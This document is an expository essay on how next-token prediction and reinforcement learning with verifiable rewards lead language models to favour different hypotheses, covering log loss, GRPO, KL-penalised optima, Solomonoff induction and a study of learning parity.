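# How reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and training on prediction lead a model to favour different hypotheses

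## Prediction, reinforcement learning and what it means to favour a hypothesis

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across a very large body of writing, to produce a *base model*. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A *reasoning model* is one that has learned through this training to write out steps before it answers.

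Neither kind of training fully determines how the model will behave. A model can usually reach the right next word or the right answer to a sum in more than one way, and a prompt usually fits more than one explanation. The method the model uses and the explanation it prefers depend on the training objective as well as on the data and the starting point. Much of the difference between the two objectives follows from a small amount of mathematics.

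### Prediction and log loss

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. The list has about 50,000 entries for GPT-3 and about 100,000 for GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). At each step of writing, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

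A base model continues a text and has no special disposition to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. This is a poor answer but a reasonable guess at how a web page with those words might go on.

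The *prediction objective* scores such guesses by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 6.6 bits for one hundredth. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss over all the tokens in the data.

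An example shows what this average rewards. Suppose that many training texts contain the sequence "2, 4, 8", and that the next number is 16 in 60% of them, 14 in 30% and something else, treated here as a single outcome, in 10%. The rule "double each number" gives 16, while the rule "add 2, then 4, then 6" gives 14.

A model that assigns 60%, 30% and 10% to the three outcomes has an average loss of 1.30 bits. A model that assigns 80%, 15% and 5% has a lower loss when the outcome is 16, but its average loss is higher, at 1.45 bits. A model that assigns 98% to 16 and splits the rest evenly has an average loss of about 2.7 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits on each of the other 40% of texts.

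No other assignment gives a lower average log loss than 60/30/10. If a model moves a small amount of probability from 16 to 14, its loss falls on the 30% of texts that continue with 14 and rises on the 60% that continue with 16. On each text, the change is inversely proportional to the probability the model already gives the number that follows, so the two effects balance only when 16 has exactly twice the probability of 14. In general, the average log loss is the entropy of the data plus the *KL divergence* of the model from the data. Entropy is the data's intrinsic unpredictability, which no model can change. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

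A predictor at this optimum is *calibrated*, meaning it gives each outcome a probability equal to how often that outcome occurs. It gives 14 a probability of 30% even though 16 is the better single guess. Likewise, it gives a less popular hypothesis probability in proportion to how often that hypothesis turns out right.

The argument applies only to contexts that recur, because only those have frequencies. Most long stretches of text occur once, so the model has to extrapolate for them, and many different extrapolations would produce the same loss on the training data.

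### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on a score instead of a text to predict. An automatic check supplies the score, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives two typical checks. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short script extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. If the task is to write a function for the Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the code and confirms that inputs of 0, 1 and 10 return 0, 1 and 55. The team that coined the term, which included Lambert, first considered calling the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" is broader, because a check can exist where there is no single correct answer, as when many different functions pass the same tests.

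*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives both objectives. Prediction maximises the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens) over a given text. RLVR maximises the expected reward E[r(o, a)], where a is the reference answer and o is a response the model generated. A *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and training is *on-policy* when the responses come from the current version of the model.

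The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the current model generates a group of responses, and each receives a score. A response's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability.

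For example, if 4 of 16 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that in a derivation of 3,000 tokens, the word "Let" therefore gets as much credit as the step that decides the argument. A lucky guess in a correct solution gets the same credit too. Over many samples the useless parts should average out, since they also appear in wrong responses, but within a single response the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the useful parts.

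RLVR differs from *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers apply the prediction objective to a chosen set of example answers. An intermediate method is to let the model answer, discard the failures and run SFT on the rest. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes the probability of a response in the filtered data as proportional to the model's own probability for that response times the chance that the filter accepts it. RLVR has no target response. The check enters the weight update directly, making the model's own responses more or less likely according to their marks.

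In the landmark paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model DeepSeek-V3 Base using GRPO without any SFT, rewarding it for a correct final answer and for the required format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became longer, and it began checking its work and trying alternatives without having been given examples of either. This version, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought (the intermediate text before the answer). The reward did not require the reasoning to stay in one language, and the later DeepSeek-R1 needed further training to correct the mixing.

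DeepSeekMath used a learned model to score answers, whereas R1-Zero used a rule-based check, which is a clearer example of a verifiable reward. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, before R1, but DeepSeek published R1's training method and weights, which is why so much of the research literature builds on R1.

### Programs, hypotheses and inductive bias

Here, a *program* is a procedure that a model can carry out to get from a question to an answer. A *hypothesis* is a candidate explanation of the data or situation in the prompt. For example, "each number is double the one before" is a hypothesis about 2, 4, 8. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one program or hypothesis over others that fit the evidence equally well. It can come from the network's architecture, the training procedure, the data, or the model that training starts with. For example, training on prediction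 may produce a bias towards simple rules.

Inductive bias operates at two levels that are easy to confuse. The first is the weights. A model that continues "2, 4, 8" with 16 may have memorised the string from thousands of pages about powers of two, or it may work out the ratio between neighbouring numbers and multiply. These are different programs with the same output, so on this line they have the same log loss and would receive the same reward. Training and its biases determine which program the weights end up containing.

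The other level is inference from a prompt, when the weights no longer change. Suppose a trained model is given the sequence 3, 6, 12, which was not in its training data. The next number could be 24, if each number is double the last, or 21, if the steps between numbers are 3, 6 and then 9. Whichever the model writes, it has in effect favoured one hypothesis over the other on the evidence of three numbers, and the probabilities it assigns to 24 and 21 show how strongly.

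A model can change its answer to one question without changing how it explains sequences in general. If reinforcement learning rewards the model for continuing "2, 4, 8" with 14, it might learn to write 14 there but still continue "3, 6, 12" with 24. It has then learned a new response to one string. If it now continues "3, 6, 12" with 21, its way of explaining sequences has shifted. The reward on the original question is the same in both cases, so only a test on new sequences can distinguish them.

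The essay *bits per sample* conjectures that this ambiguity partly explains the uneven performance of reasoning models, which can excel in programming contests yet leave foreseeable bugs in ordinary code. It suggests that RLVR may not distinguish a response produced by a general procedure from one produced by matching the problem's shape to a familiar routine. Training then reinforces the routine because it appears often in the samples, while the general procedure rarely appears. The essay offers no experimental evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because the checker evaluates only answers.

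### Reward with a penalty for moving away

If an objective counts only reward and one response scores highest, the best policy produces that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that this policy would still be optimal even if the learner explored every possible response and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

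The usual remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from the model it started as. Write π₀ for the old model, π for the new one and r(x) for the reward of response x. The objective becomes

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

with the average taken over responses drawn from π. The coefficient β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the old model. The optimum has a simple form:

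π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. KL(π, π₀) is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over responses drawn from π. By the definition of π*, log π₀(x) equals log π*(x) − r(x)/β + log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes the two reward terms cancel, and what remains is

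β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The term with Z does not depend on π. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π, π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues treat the old model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. On this reading, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty conditions the base model on the information that its response scores well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a small β makes the evidence nearly decisive, while a large β produces a modest update. A reward for 14 is evidence about the checker's standard, not about how often 14 follows 2, 4, 8 in the world's texts.

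Applied to the number sequence, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the following probabilities.

| Training | 16 | 14 | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Checker accepts 14 only, β = 0.5 | 21% | 76% | 3% |
| Checker accepts 14 only, β = 0.2 | 1% | 98% | under 1% |
| Checker accepts 16 and 14, β = 0.5 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
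| Checker accepts 16 and 14, β = 0.2 | 67% | 33% | under 1% |
| Checker accepts 14 only, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Checker accepts 16 and 14, no penalty | any split | any split | 0% |

In the second row, multiplying by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 raises the weight of outcome 14 from 0.3 to 2.22. The other two outcomes keep their combined weight of 0.7, so the total is 2.92 and outcome 14 has 76% of it.

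When the checker accepts both 16 and 14, both weights grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1. Korbak and colleagues observe the same for yes-or-no requirements, such as a rule that a chatbot must never swear. Conditioning on the rule removes every response that contains a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The same holds for programs, because a response includes the chain of thought. If two routes to an accepted answer are equally reliable, the one the base model took more often remains more frequent by the same ratio. The penalty therefore preserves the base model's inductive bias among responses that receive the same reward.

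Without the penalty, the objective does not depend on that ratio. A policy that always answers 16, one that always answers 14 and one that alternates between them all get full reward. The optimum keeps the ratio at 2 to 1 for any β above zero, however small, but in the last row of the table, where β is exactly zero, the ratio depends on the details of the training process.

The two objectives also favour different behaviour when the right answer is uncertain. Suppose 16 is correct in 60% of cases, 14 in 30% and the third outcome in 10%, and the prompt gives no indication of which case applies. A policy that always answers 16 earns an average reward of 0.60, while one that answers in proportion to the frequencies earns 0.46. Reward alone therefore favours committing to the best-supported hypothesis, even though giving it all the probability would make the expected log loss infinite. A penalty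 with β = 0.5 produces an intermediate policy, which answers 16 about 75% of the time and 14 about 21%. After such training, a policy's probabilities are the rates at which it gives each answer, and are no longer a reliable estimate of how often that answer is true.

DeepSeekMath used a penalty coefficient β of 0.04. With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula implies that training to the optimum would multiply the odds of an accepted answer by exp(25), about 72 billion, so the penalised optimum is close to a strict filter. The formula fits GRPO less exactly, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the reward's scale from question to question. DeepSeekMath also describes an iterative version that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. If each round reached its optimum and the reward stayed the same, two rounds at β = 0.5 would equal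 one at 0.25, so the original model would constrain the policy less after each replacement.

Many recipes leave the penalty out. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save memory. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used no penalty in one set of experiments and a coefficient of 0.001 in another. Leaving it out may matter less than the theory suggests, since no real run reaches its optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance.

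Still, *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a tendency towards collapse in training without regularisation. The entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its choices are, falls quickly while performance rises, and performance levels off once the entropy has gone. The paper also proves that, for a standard form of policy, the size of the learning gradient is at most twice the entropy, so a policy learns very little once its responses barely vary.

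The Bayesian account also has gaps, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It identifies the end point of training but explains little about how the model gets there. For instance, it does not explain why reward in earlier experiments with human feedback grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

Korbak and colleagues also point out that supervised training minimises a KL divergence, but with the arguments in the reverse order from penalised reinforcement learning. Prediction averages over the data, so the loss is severe when the model gives almost no probability to something in the data. Penalised reinforcement learning averages over the model's own responses, so the loss is severe when the model produces something to which the target distribution gives almost no probability. If the model can match the target exactly, both directions have the same optimum. If it cannot,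 it will tend to spread its probability across the whole target under prediction, while under reinforcement learning it can settle on one part and neglect the rest.

### How much information a mark carries

The objectives differ, too, in how much they tell the model. If a model succeeds with probability p, a right-or-wrong mark carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. *bits per sample* uses this formula to show how the information depends on the success rate. It peaks at 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2% it is 0.14 bits, and at one in 100,000 it is about 0.0002, because the mark almost always says "wrong" and that was to be expected.

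Morris and colleagues compare the two methods more generally. When reinforcement learning samples k responses to a prompt, the information relevant to the task is in the rewards. It equals k times the entropy of the reward, which is at most k bits when the reward is binary. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a complete worked answer, and the loss covers every token of it, whether or not the token matters to the task.

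*bits per sample* compares the information in a mark with −log₂ p, the information in being told the correct answer, which is 5.6 bits at p = 2%. A mark can never give more information than the answer. The paper's graph appears to show reinforcement learning ahead at success rates above one half only because it compares an average over outcomes with the surprise of one particular outcome. In the number example, learning which continuation is correct gives 1.30 bits on average, while learning only whether 16 is correct gives 0.97.

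Over a whole training run, prediction can supply far more information than reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, the initial training on prediction, against less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million responses in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 samples per question. At one bit per response, that is at most 5.3 million bits. Fewer than two million tokens of ordinary text would supply as much at 3 bits per token. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less in either case.

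Some bits are also more useful than others. Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, explains this by arguing that nearly all the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to any given task, whereas the reward concerns only the task. A few bits of information about the task are enough if the base model is already close to the desired behaviour, but not if it has to learn a language from scratch.

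Morris and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, and trained only a tiny add-on to solve GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The model's accuracy was 76% before training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 91% with 13 trainable parameters and 95% with 120, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same numbers of parameters raised it to 83% and 84%. This is the result we would expect if SFT has to store irrelevant detail along with the useful part, and so runs out of room first.

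I would not read too much into the 15-point gain, however,

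## A text predictor tested on the output of random programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to choose among the rules that fit the start of a sequence, favouring those that a short computer program can express. Some researchers argue that base models approximate this method, called Solomonoff induction, when they continue a prompt. If those researchers are right, training on prediction gives a model a general preference for simple explanations. Rewarding a model for right answers may not have the same effect.

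### Weighting programs by their length

Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the sequence. A program here is a string of bits that some fixed general-purpose machine can run, and a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards every program whose output contradicts the data and predicts with the rest, in proportion to their weights. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, write the total weight of the programs that survive the data x as

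M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the symbol a comes next is then M(xa)/M(x).

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The rule "alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0" has a five-bit program, and so a prior of 1/32, and "fair coin" has the remaining 31/32. We can think of the coin hypothesis as a huge family of programs, each of which prints one fixed string of coin tosses. Each new bit rules out half of the remaining programs, but an alternating sequence that starts with 0 never contradicts the rule. After n alternating bits, the coin's weight is 31/32 × 2^−n and the rule's is still 1/32, so the odds on the rule are 2^n to 31. These odds are 16 to 31 after four bits and 32 to 31 after five, so the rule becomes more probable than the coin at the fifth bit.

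| Alternating bits seen | Probability of the rule | Probability that the next bit fits the rule | Total log loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 51.6% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 11.4% | 55.7% | 1.87 bits |
| 4 | 34.0% | 67.0% | 3.45 bits |
| 5 | 50.8% | 75.4% | 4.02 bits |
| 10 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 4.96 bits |

The total loss never exceeds 5 bits, the length of the rule's program, however long the sequence is. A predictor that always assumed a fair coin would lose 100 bits on a sequence of 100 symbols. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the general result that if a hypothesis has a starting weight of w, the mixture assigns the data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis does. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most −log₂ w bits on any sequence, however long.

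No computer can carry out the full method, because there are infinitely many programs and no procedure can identify in advance all those that run forever without printing anything more.

### How log loss charges for slow learning

Log loss summed along a sequence is also the length of an encoding of that sequence. If a sender and a receiver have the same predictor, the sender can transmit each symbol in about as many bits as the predictor's log loss on it. Because the predictor updates after every symbol, the total includes the extra bits caused by mistakes it made while it was still learning. This is called *prequential* coding, from "predictive" and "sequential".

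*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It treats the network's weights as a learner, and the network's activations after reading part of a sequence as the explanation learned so far. The next-token loss summed over the sequence is then exactly the prequential code length, so training on prediction searches for a learner that reaches a good explanation quickly.

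Quick learning favours simple explanations because a learner has limited starting weight to distribute among hypotheses. A hypothesis that has memorised the whole string of 100 alternating bits fits it as perfectly as the rule does, but there are 2^100 strings of that length. If the learner treats them equally, each starts with a weight of at most 2^−100. The learner's total prediction loss is then at least 100 bits if it relies on memorisation, which is no better than the coin, compared with 5 bits if it uses the rule.

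However, "simple" here means short in the code the model has learned. Training on many sequences moves the starting weight towards the rules that recur in them, so a rule that is common in the training data has a short code even if it takes a paragraph to describe. The argument explains why a base model should prefer explanations that are simple in this sense, which may not match anyone else's idea of simplicity.

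To isolate the effect, Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in two ways. In both, the network read a set of input–output pairs and predicted the output for one more input. That input was new in one case and repeated from the set in the other, so the second network only had to fit data it had already seen. A narrow bottleneck prevented it from looking the answer up. Given 15 points from a noisy straight line or cubic curve, the network trained on repeats produced high-degree polynomials that followed the noise, while the one trained on new inputs produced simpler curves closer to the true line or curve. Training on new inputs helped most with few examples and on harder tasks, and the advantage disappeared once there were enough examples to rule out most wrong explanations.

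A reward based only on the final answer does not penalise slow learning. Consider two predictors on the alternating sequence, one that gives the rule a starting weight of 2^−5 and one that gives it 2^−40. After 60 bits, both give the rule a probability close to 1, and each outputs the correct next bit with a probability above 99.999%. If only that bit is graded, both receive a reward of 1 practically every time. But their total log losses over the sequence are about 5 bits and 40 bits, so the prediction objective strongly favours the first predictor.

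A training set with many short prompts would still reward quick learning, because when the question comes after only ten bits, the quick learner answers correctly 98.5% of the time and the slow one about 50%. Elmoznino and colleagues also trained a network with the loss computed on only the second half of each sequence, and found a longer code length and less pressure towards simple models. They still used log loss, so this is evidence about scoring late, not about marking answers right or wrong.

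### GPT-2 and networks trained on random programs

The most direct way to make a network approximate Solomonoff induction is to train it on the outputs of random programs. If a machine runs random bits as a program, each ℓ-bit program has probability 2^−ℓ of being run, so the outputs follow Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, generated such outputs, limiting each program to 1,000 computing steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. They trained several kinds of network to predict these outputs, using 500,000 training steps of 128 sequences each.

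Larger networks generally did better, and all of them beat a benchmark based on the length of the program that generated each sequence. This is an achievement, since the networks never saw those programs, but the benchmark is loose because it counts only one program for each output. Solomonoff's predictor would beat it too, because it adds up the weights of every program that produces the same output.

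A second set of data, from Markov sources, allowed a stricter comparison. In a Markov source, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on a limited number of preceding symbols. The optimal predictor for the sources in this experiment is computable and averages over the possible sources by Bayes' rule. The largest transformer trained on this data matched this predictor almost exactly. Training with log loss can therefore produce a network that weighs hypotheses as Bayes' rule requires, with a prior that comes from its training data. But the transformers did badly on sequences four times as long as those in training. Transformers trained on random programs also showed only a small gain in accuracy on a separate set of algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of the ideal method.

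These networks were all trained on artificial sequences. In a one-week project, a theoretical computer scientist tested whether a model trained only on text would also predict the output of random programs. He used GPT-2, a family of base models that OpenAI released in several sizes in 2019. He adapted the Google DeepMind generator to produce 10,000 binary sequences and gave them to the models as digits separated by commas. He kept only the probabilities for 0 and 1 and rescaled them to sum to one. For comparison, he trained a transformer on the output of random programs for 52,000 steps, about a tenth as many as in the Google DeepMind run, and fitted Markov-type predictors to another 10,000 sequences.

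The specially trained transformer had the lowest average loss, but not by much. All the GPT-2 models easily beat the Markov-type predictors, which improved little when allowed to look further back. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they did slightly better on long sequences. The experimenter tentatively suggested that a larger model may have a stronger bias towards other kinds of data, and so need longer to adapt to the task.

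He had designed the test to try to refute the idea that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. A poor result would have been strong evidence against the idea, but a good result is only weak evidence for it, and he remained unsure whether GPT-2 does something else that happens to work. For example, it might find an earlier stretch that matches the latest bits and copy whatever followed it. This would work well on any repetitive output, including patterns too long for a Markov-type predictor. The comparison with the specially trained transformer is also uncertain, because that model was trained only briefly and did badly at late positions, which few of the sequences reached.

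The two experiments gave different results for model size, as one would expect if a network's prior comes from its training data. A larger network gets closer to the distribution it was trained on, which was random programs for one network and text for GPT-2. Getting closer to the distribution of text may or may not help GPT-2 predict the output of random programs.

### The dispute over universal priors

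Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue for the much stronger claim that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. For any text x, they build a program from the model's weights, a compressed version of x, a count of decoding steps and a random seed. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed version and the greater the program's weight in M(x). M(x) sums the weights of all such programs and many others, so the combined weight of these programs is a lower bound on M(x), and training raises that bound.

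The obstacle is the model's size. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits, so a program that includes them would have a negligible starting weight. Wan and Mei avoid this problem by building the weights into the universal machine itself. Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, makes an objection that applies to their proof, though he does not discuss the proof itself. For any computable predictor, even a Markov model or a fair coin, one can choose a universal machine and limits on the computation so that the predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Language models therefore approximate Solomonoff induction only in a sense that does not explain why they predict better than a coin.

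Lower bounds on the prior M also do not determine its predictions, because each prediction is a ratio, M(xa)/M(x). If the true values are 0.09 and 0.10, the prediction is 90%, but lower bounds of 0.01 and 0.05 would give 20%.

Wan and Mei also tested text classification with ten worked examples in the prompt, choosing either the examples on which the model was least confident of the right label or those on which it was most confident. The low-confidence examples gave higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This result is useful, but it hardly tests the connection with Solomonoff, because many theories of learning imply that a model gains more from examples that are difficult for it.

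Sterkenburg argues more broadly that no prior is universal in the way the theory's defenders claim, because program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. If the alternating rule needed 20 bits instead of 5, it would become the favoured rule at the twentieth bit instead of the fifth. Defenders reply that any universal machine can emulate any other, so switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, and when a prompt contains only three numbers, a difference of 15 bits is enough to determine which rule is favoured.

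A proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor has a loss of at least 1 bit at every step. Solomonoff's method can learn every computable pattern only because the method itself is not computable. Language models are computable, so each has computable patterns it will never learn from a prompt.

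Some failures occur without a purpose-built sequence. Elmoznino and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the model is given guesses at a hidden eight-digit code and has to predict how many digits of a new guess are right. Even with a description of the task, GPT-4 did worse than a baseline that used the frequency of each answer in the prompt. A far smaller transformer trained on such games did much better than both.

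Data and log loss do not completely determine the prior either, because the architecture also affects it. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on strings that begin with b and contain an even number of a's, then gave them prompts that began with a. These prompts break the first rule, but the network can still obey the second. A transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, had almost the same test loss, 0.277 and 0.276. The LSTM kept the number of a's even in 86% of its completions and the transformer in 45%, where chance is 50%, although the transformer's results varied widely between training runs. The transformer did better on several more complex languages. It is hard to explain why networks with almost the same loss keep different rules if lower loss always means a closer approach to one ideal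 predictor.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method succeeds. The guarantee of eventual success requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight, so it would hold even if complicated programs had more weight than simple ones. That is right about the long run, but when evidence is thin, the weights determine the prediction. For a language model, it is therefore more useful to ask which rules its training has led it to favour than whether its prior is universal.

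### Time to a solution

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, argue that compression is the wrong standard for reasoning models. If a checker is available, a solver can try every possible answer until one passes, so it needs no learning to be right in the end. What learning gives it is speed. They build on a result of Leonid Levin and Solomonoff, who showed that one general solver can handle any checkable task in a time of at most

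2^ℓ(A) × (time taken by A),

where A is the best specialised solver for the task and ℓ(A) is the length of its program. The factor 2^ℓ(A) is the inverse of A's weight in Solomonoff's prior, and it can be astronomically large. Experience reduces it by making useful programs shorter to express, as when a mathematician gives a frequent series of steps a name.

For a model that writes out its reasoning, Achille and Soatto measure the effort of finding a particular solution as the solution's length divided by its probability. If the model produces a 1,000-token solution once in 1,024 attempts, the effort is about a million tokens. If training raises the probability to 1 in 32, the effort falls to 32,000 tokens.

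This example also shows that better compression can make a search faster. The log loss on the solution has fallen from 10 bits to 5, and the search has become 2^5 = 32 times faster. Achille and Soatto prove in general that each bit saved in compressing a solution halves the time to find it. They disagree with the compression view partly about what a model should compress. A lower loss on recipes and news reports helps a solver only to the extent that it makes successful solutions more probable.

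Time changes which solutions a model should favour. Suppose two routes to an answer are equally common in the training data, but one takes 100 steps and the other 10,000. A calibrated predictor gives them the same probability, and both earn the same reward if correct answers are rewarded with no penalty for time. Achille and Soatto show that a solver which tries one route at a time should choose each in proportion to its probability divided by its length, so in this case it should choose the short route 99% of the time. They warn that without a penalty for time, a sufficiently powerful model could become a "savant" that finds answers by brute force and learns nothing it can use elsewhere.

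They also challenge the preference for simplicity with a limit on how much past data can help. The gain in speed, measured in bits, cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the process behind the data. A simple world therefore offers little to learn, and data drawn from Solomonoff's prior would offer almost nothing. The theorem concerns an ideal solver that has Solomonoff's prior from the start, so it is compatible with the Google DeepMind experiment, in which networks that had to acquire that prior learned a good deal from such data.

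Achille and Soatto restrict their theory to tasks with a checker, and acknowledge that most real problems also require learning from uncertain data. If a solver has seen 3, 6, 12 and cannot test its guess, it cannot determine whether the next number is 24 or 21 by searching for longer. Likewise, a reasoning model that must guess a hidden rule before anyone marks its answer can use extra time to find more candidate rules, but its choice among those that fit still depends on how much weight it gives each one.

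## Computing parity: a rare step-by-step solution against a common guess

A string of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of 1s, and odd parity otherwise. The rule takes one line of code, so Solomonoff's method, which favours short programs, would learn it quickly. A neural network trained to predict the parity of millions of strings can still do no better than chance, unless some of the examples show the intermediate steps.

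Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied training data in which only a minority of examples show the step-by-step solution to parity. The network then has two programs for the same question, the step-by-step solution and a guess. Training on prediction keeps the two in the same proportions as in the data, while reinforcement learning quickly eliminates the guess.

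### Answers with and without working

Each bit is +1 or −1, so the parity is the product of all the bits. Every training example begins with a string of random bits. In a fraction p of the examples, the running product after each bit follows the string, and the last of these products is the answer. In the other examples, only the answer follows. For the string +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the long version continues with +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and the short version with a single −1. Both versions finish with a marker that ends the text.

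The short version is hard to learn because changing any one bit reverses the parity, so a network that uses 49 bits out of 50 still has only a 50% chance of being right. Training improves a network through small adjustments that each have to lower the loss a little, but here a rule that uses almost all the bits has the same loss as no rule at all. Memorising the answers doesn't help either, because there are about 10^15 strings of 50 bits. Learning theorists believe that the number of examples ordinary training needs grows exponentially with the length of the string.

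The difficulty in learning parity is finding the right weights by gradual improvement. Even a shallow transformer is large enough to represent the rule, with one layer to add up the bits and another to work out the parity of the total.

The running products are much easier to learn. Each one is the previous product times the next bit, so the network has to locate two values and learn four cases. Its loss falls as soon as it gets some of these steps right.

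### Results with 50 bits

Tsilivis and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-type transformer from scratch on 50-bit strings. They used 256 new strings at each of 50,000 steps, or 12.8 million in total. They generated the model's answers both by *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, and by *sampling*, which draws each token according to the model's probabilities.

With p = 0.75, greedy accuracy soon reached 100% and stayed there. With p = 0.25, it was still at chance (50%) at the end of training, and the greedy responses were short. Yet sampled answers from the same model were right about 62.5% of the time. For every value of p, sampled accuracy ended at (p + 1)/2.

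The formula follows from how often the model used each program. With probability p, it wrote a long response and was always right. Otherwise it guessed and was right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore p + (1 − p)/2, which equals (p + 1)/2. The model was calibrated about length, as log loss requires. It matched the share of long responses in the data, regardless of whether long or short responses were more often correct.

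So the weights already contained the step-by-step program, even though greedy accuracy showed no sign of it. Sampling repeatedly and taking a majority vote would have revealed it. If each sampled answer is independently right 62.5% of the time, a majority vote over 101 answers is right more than 99% of the time.

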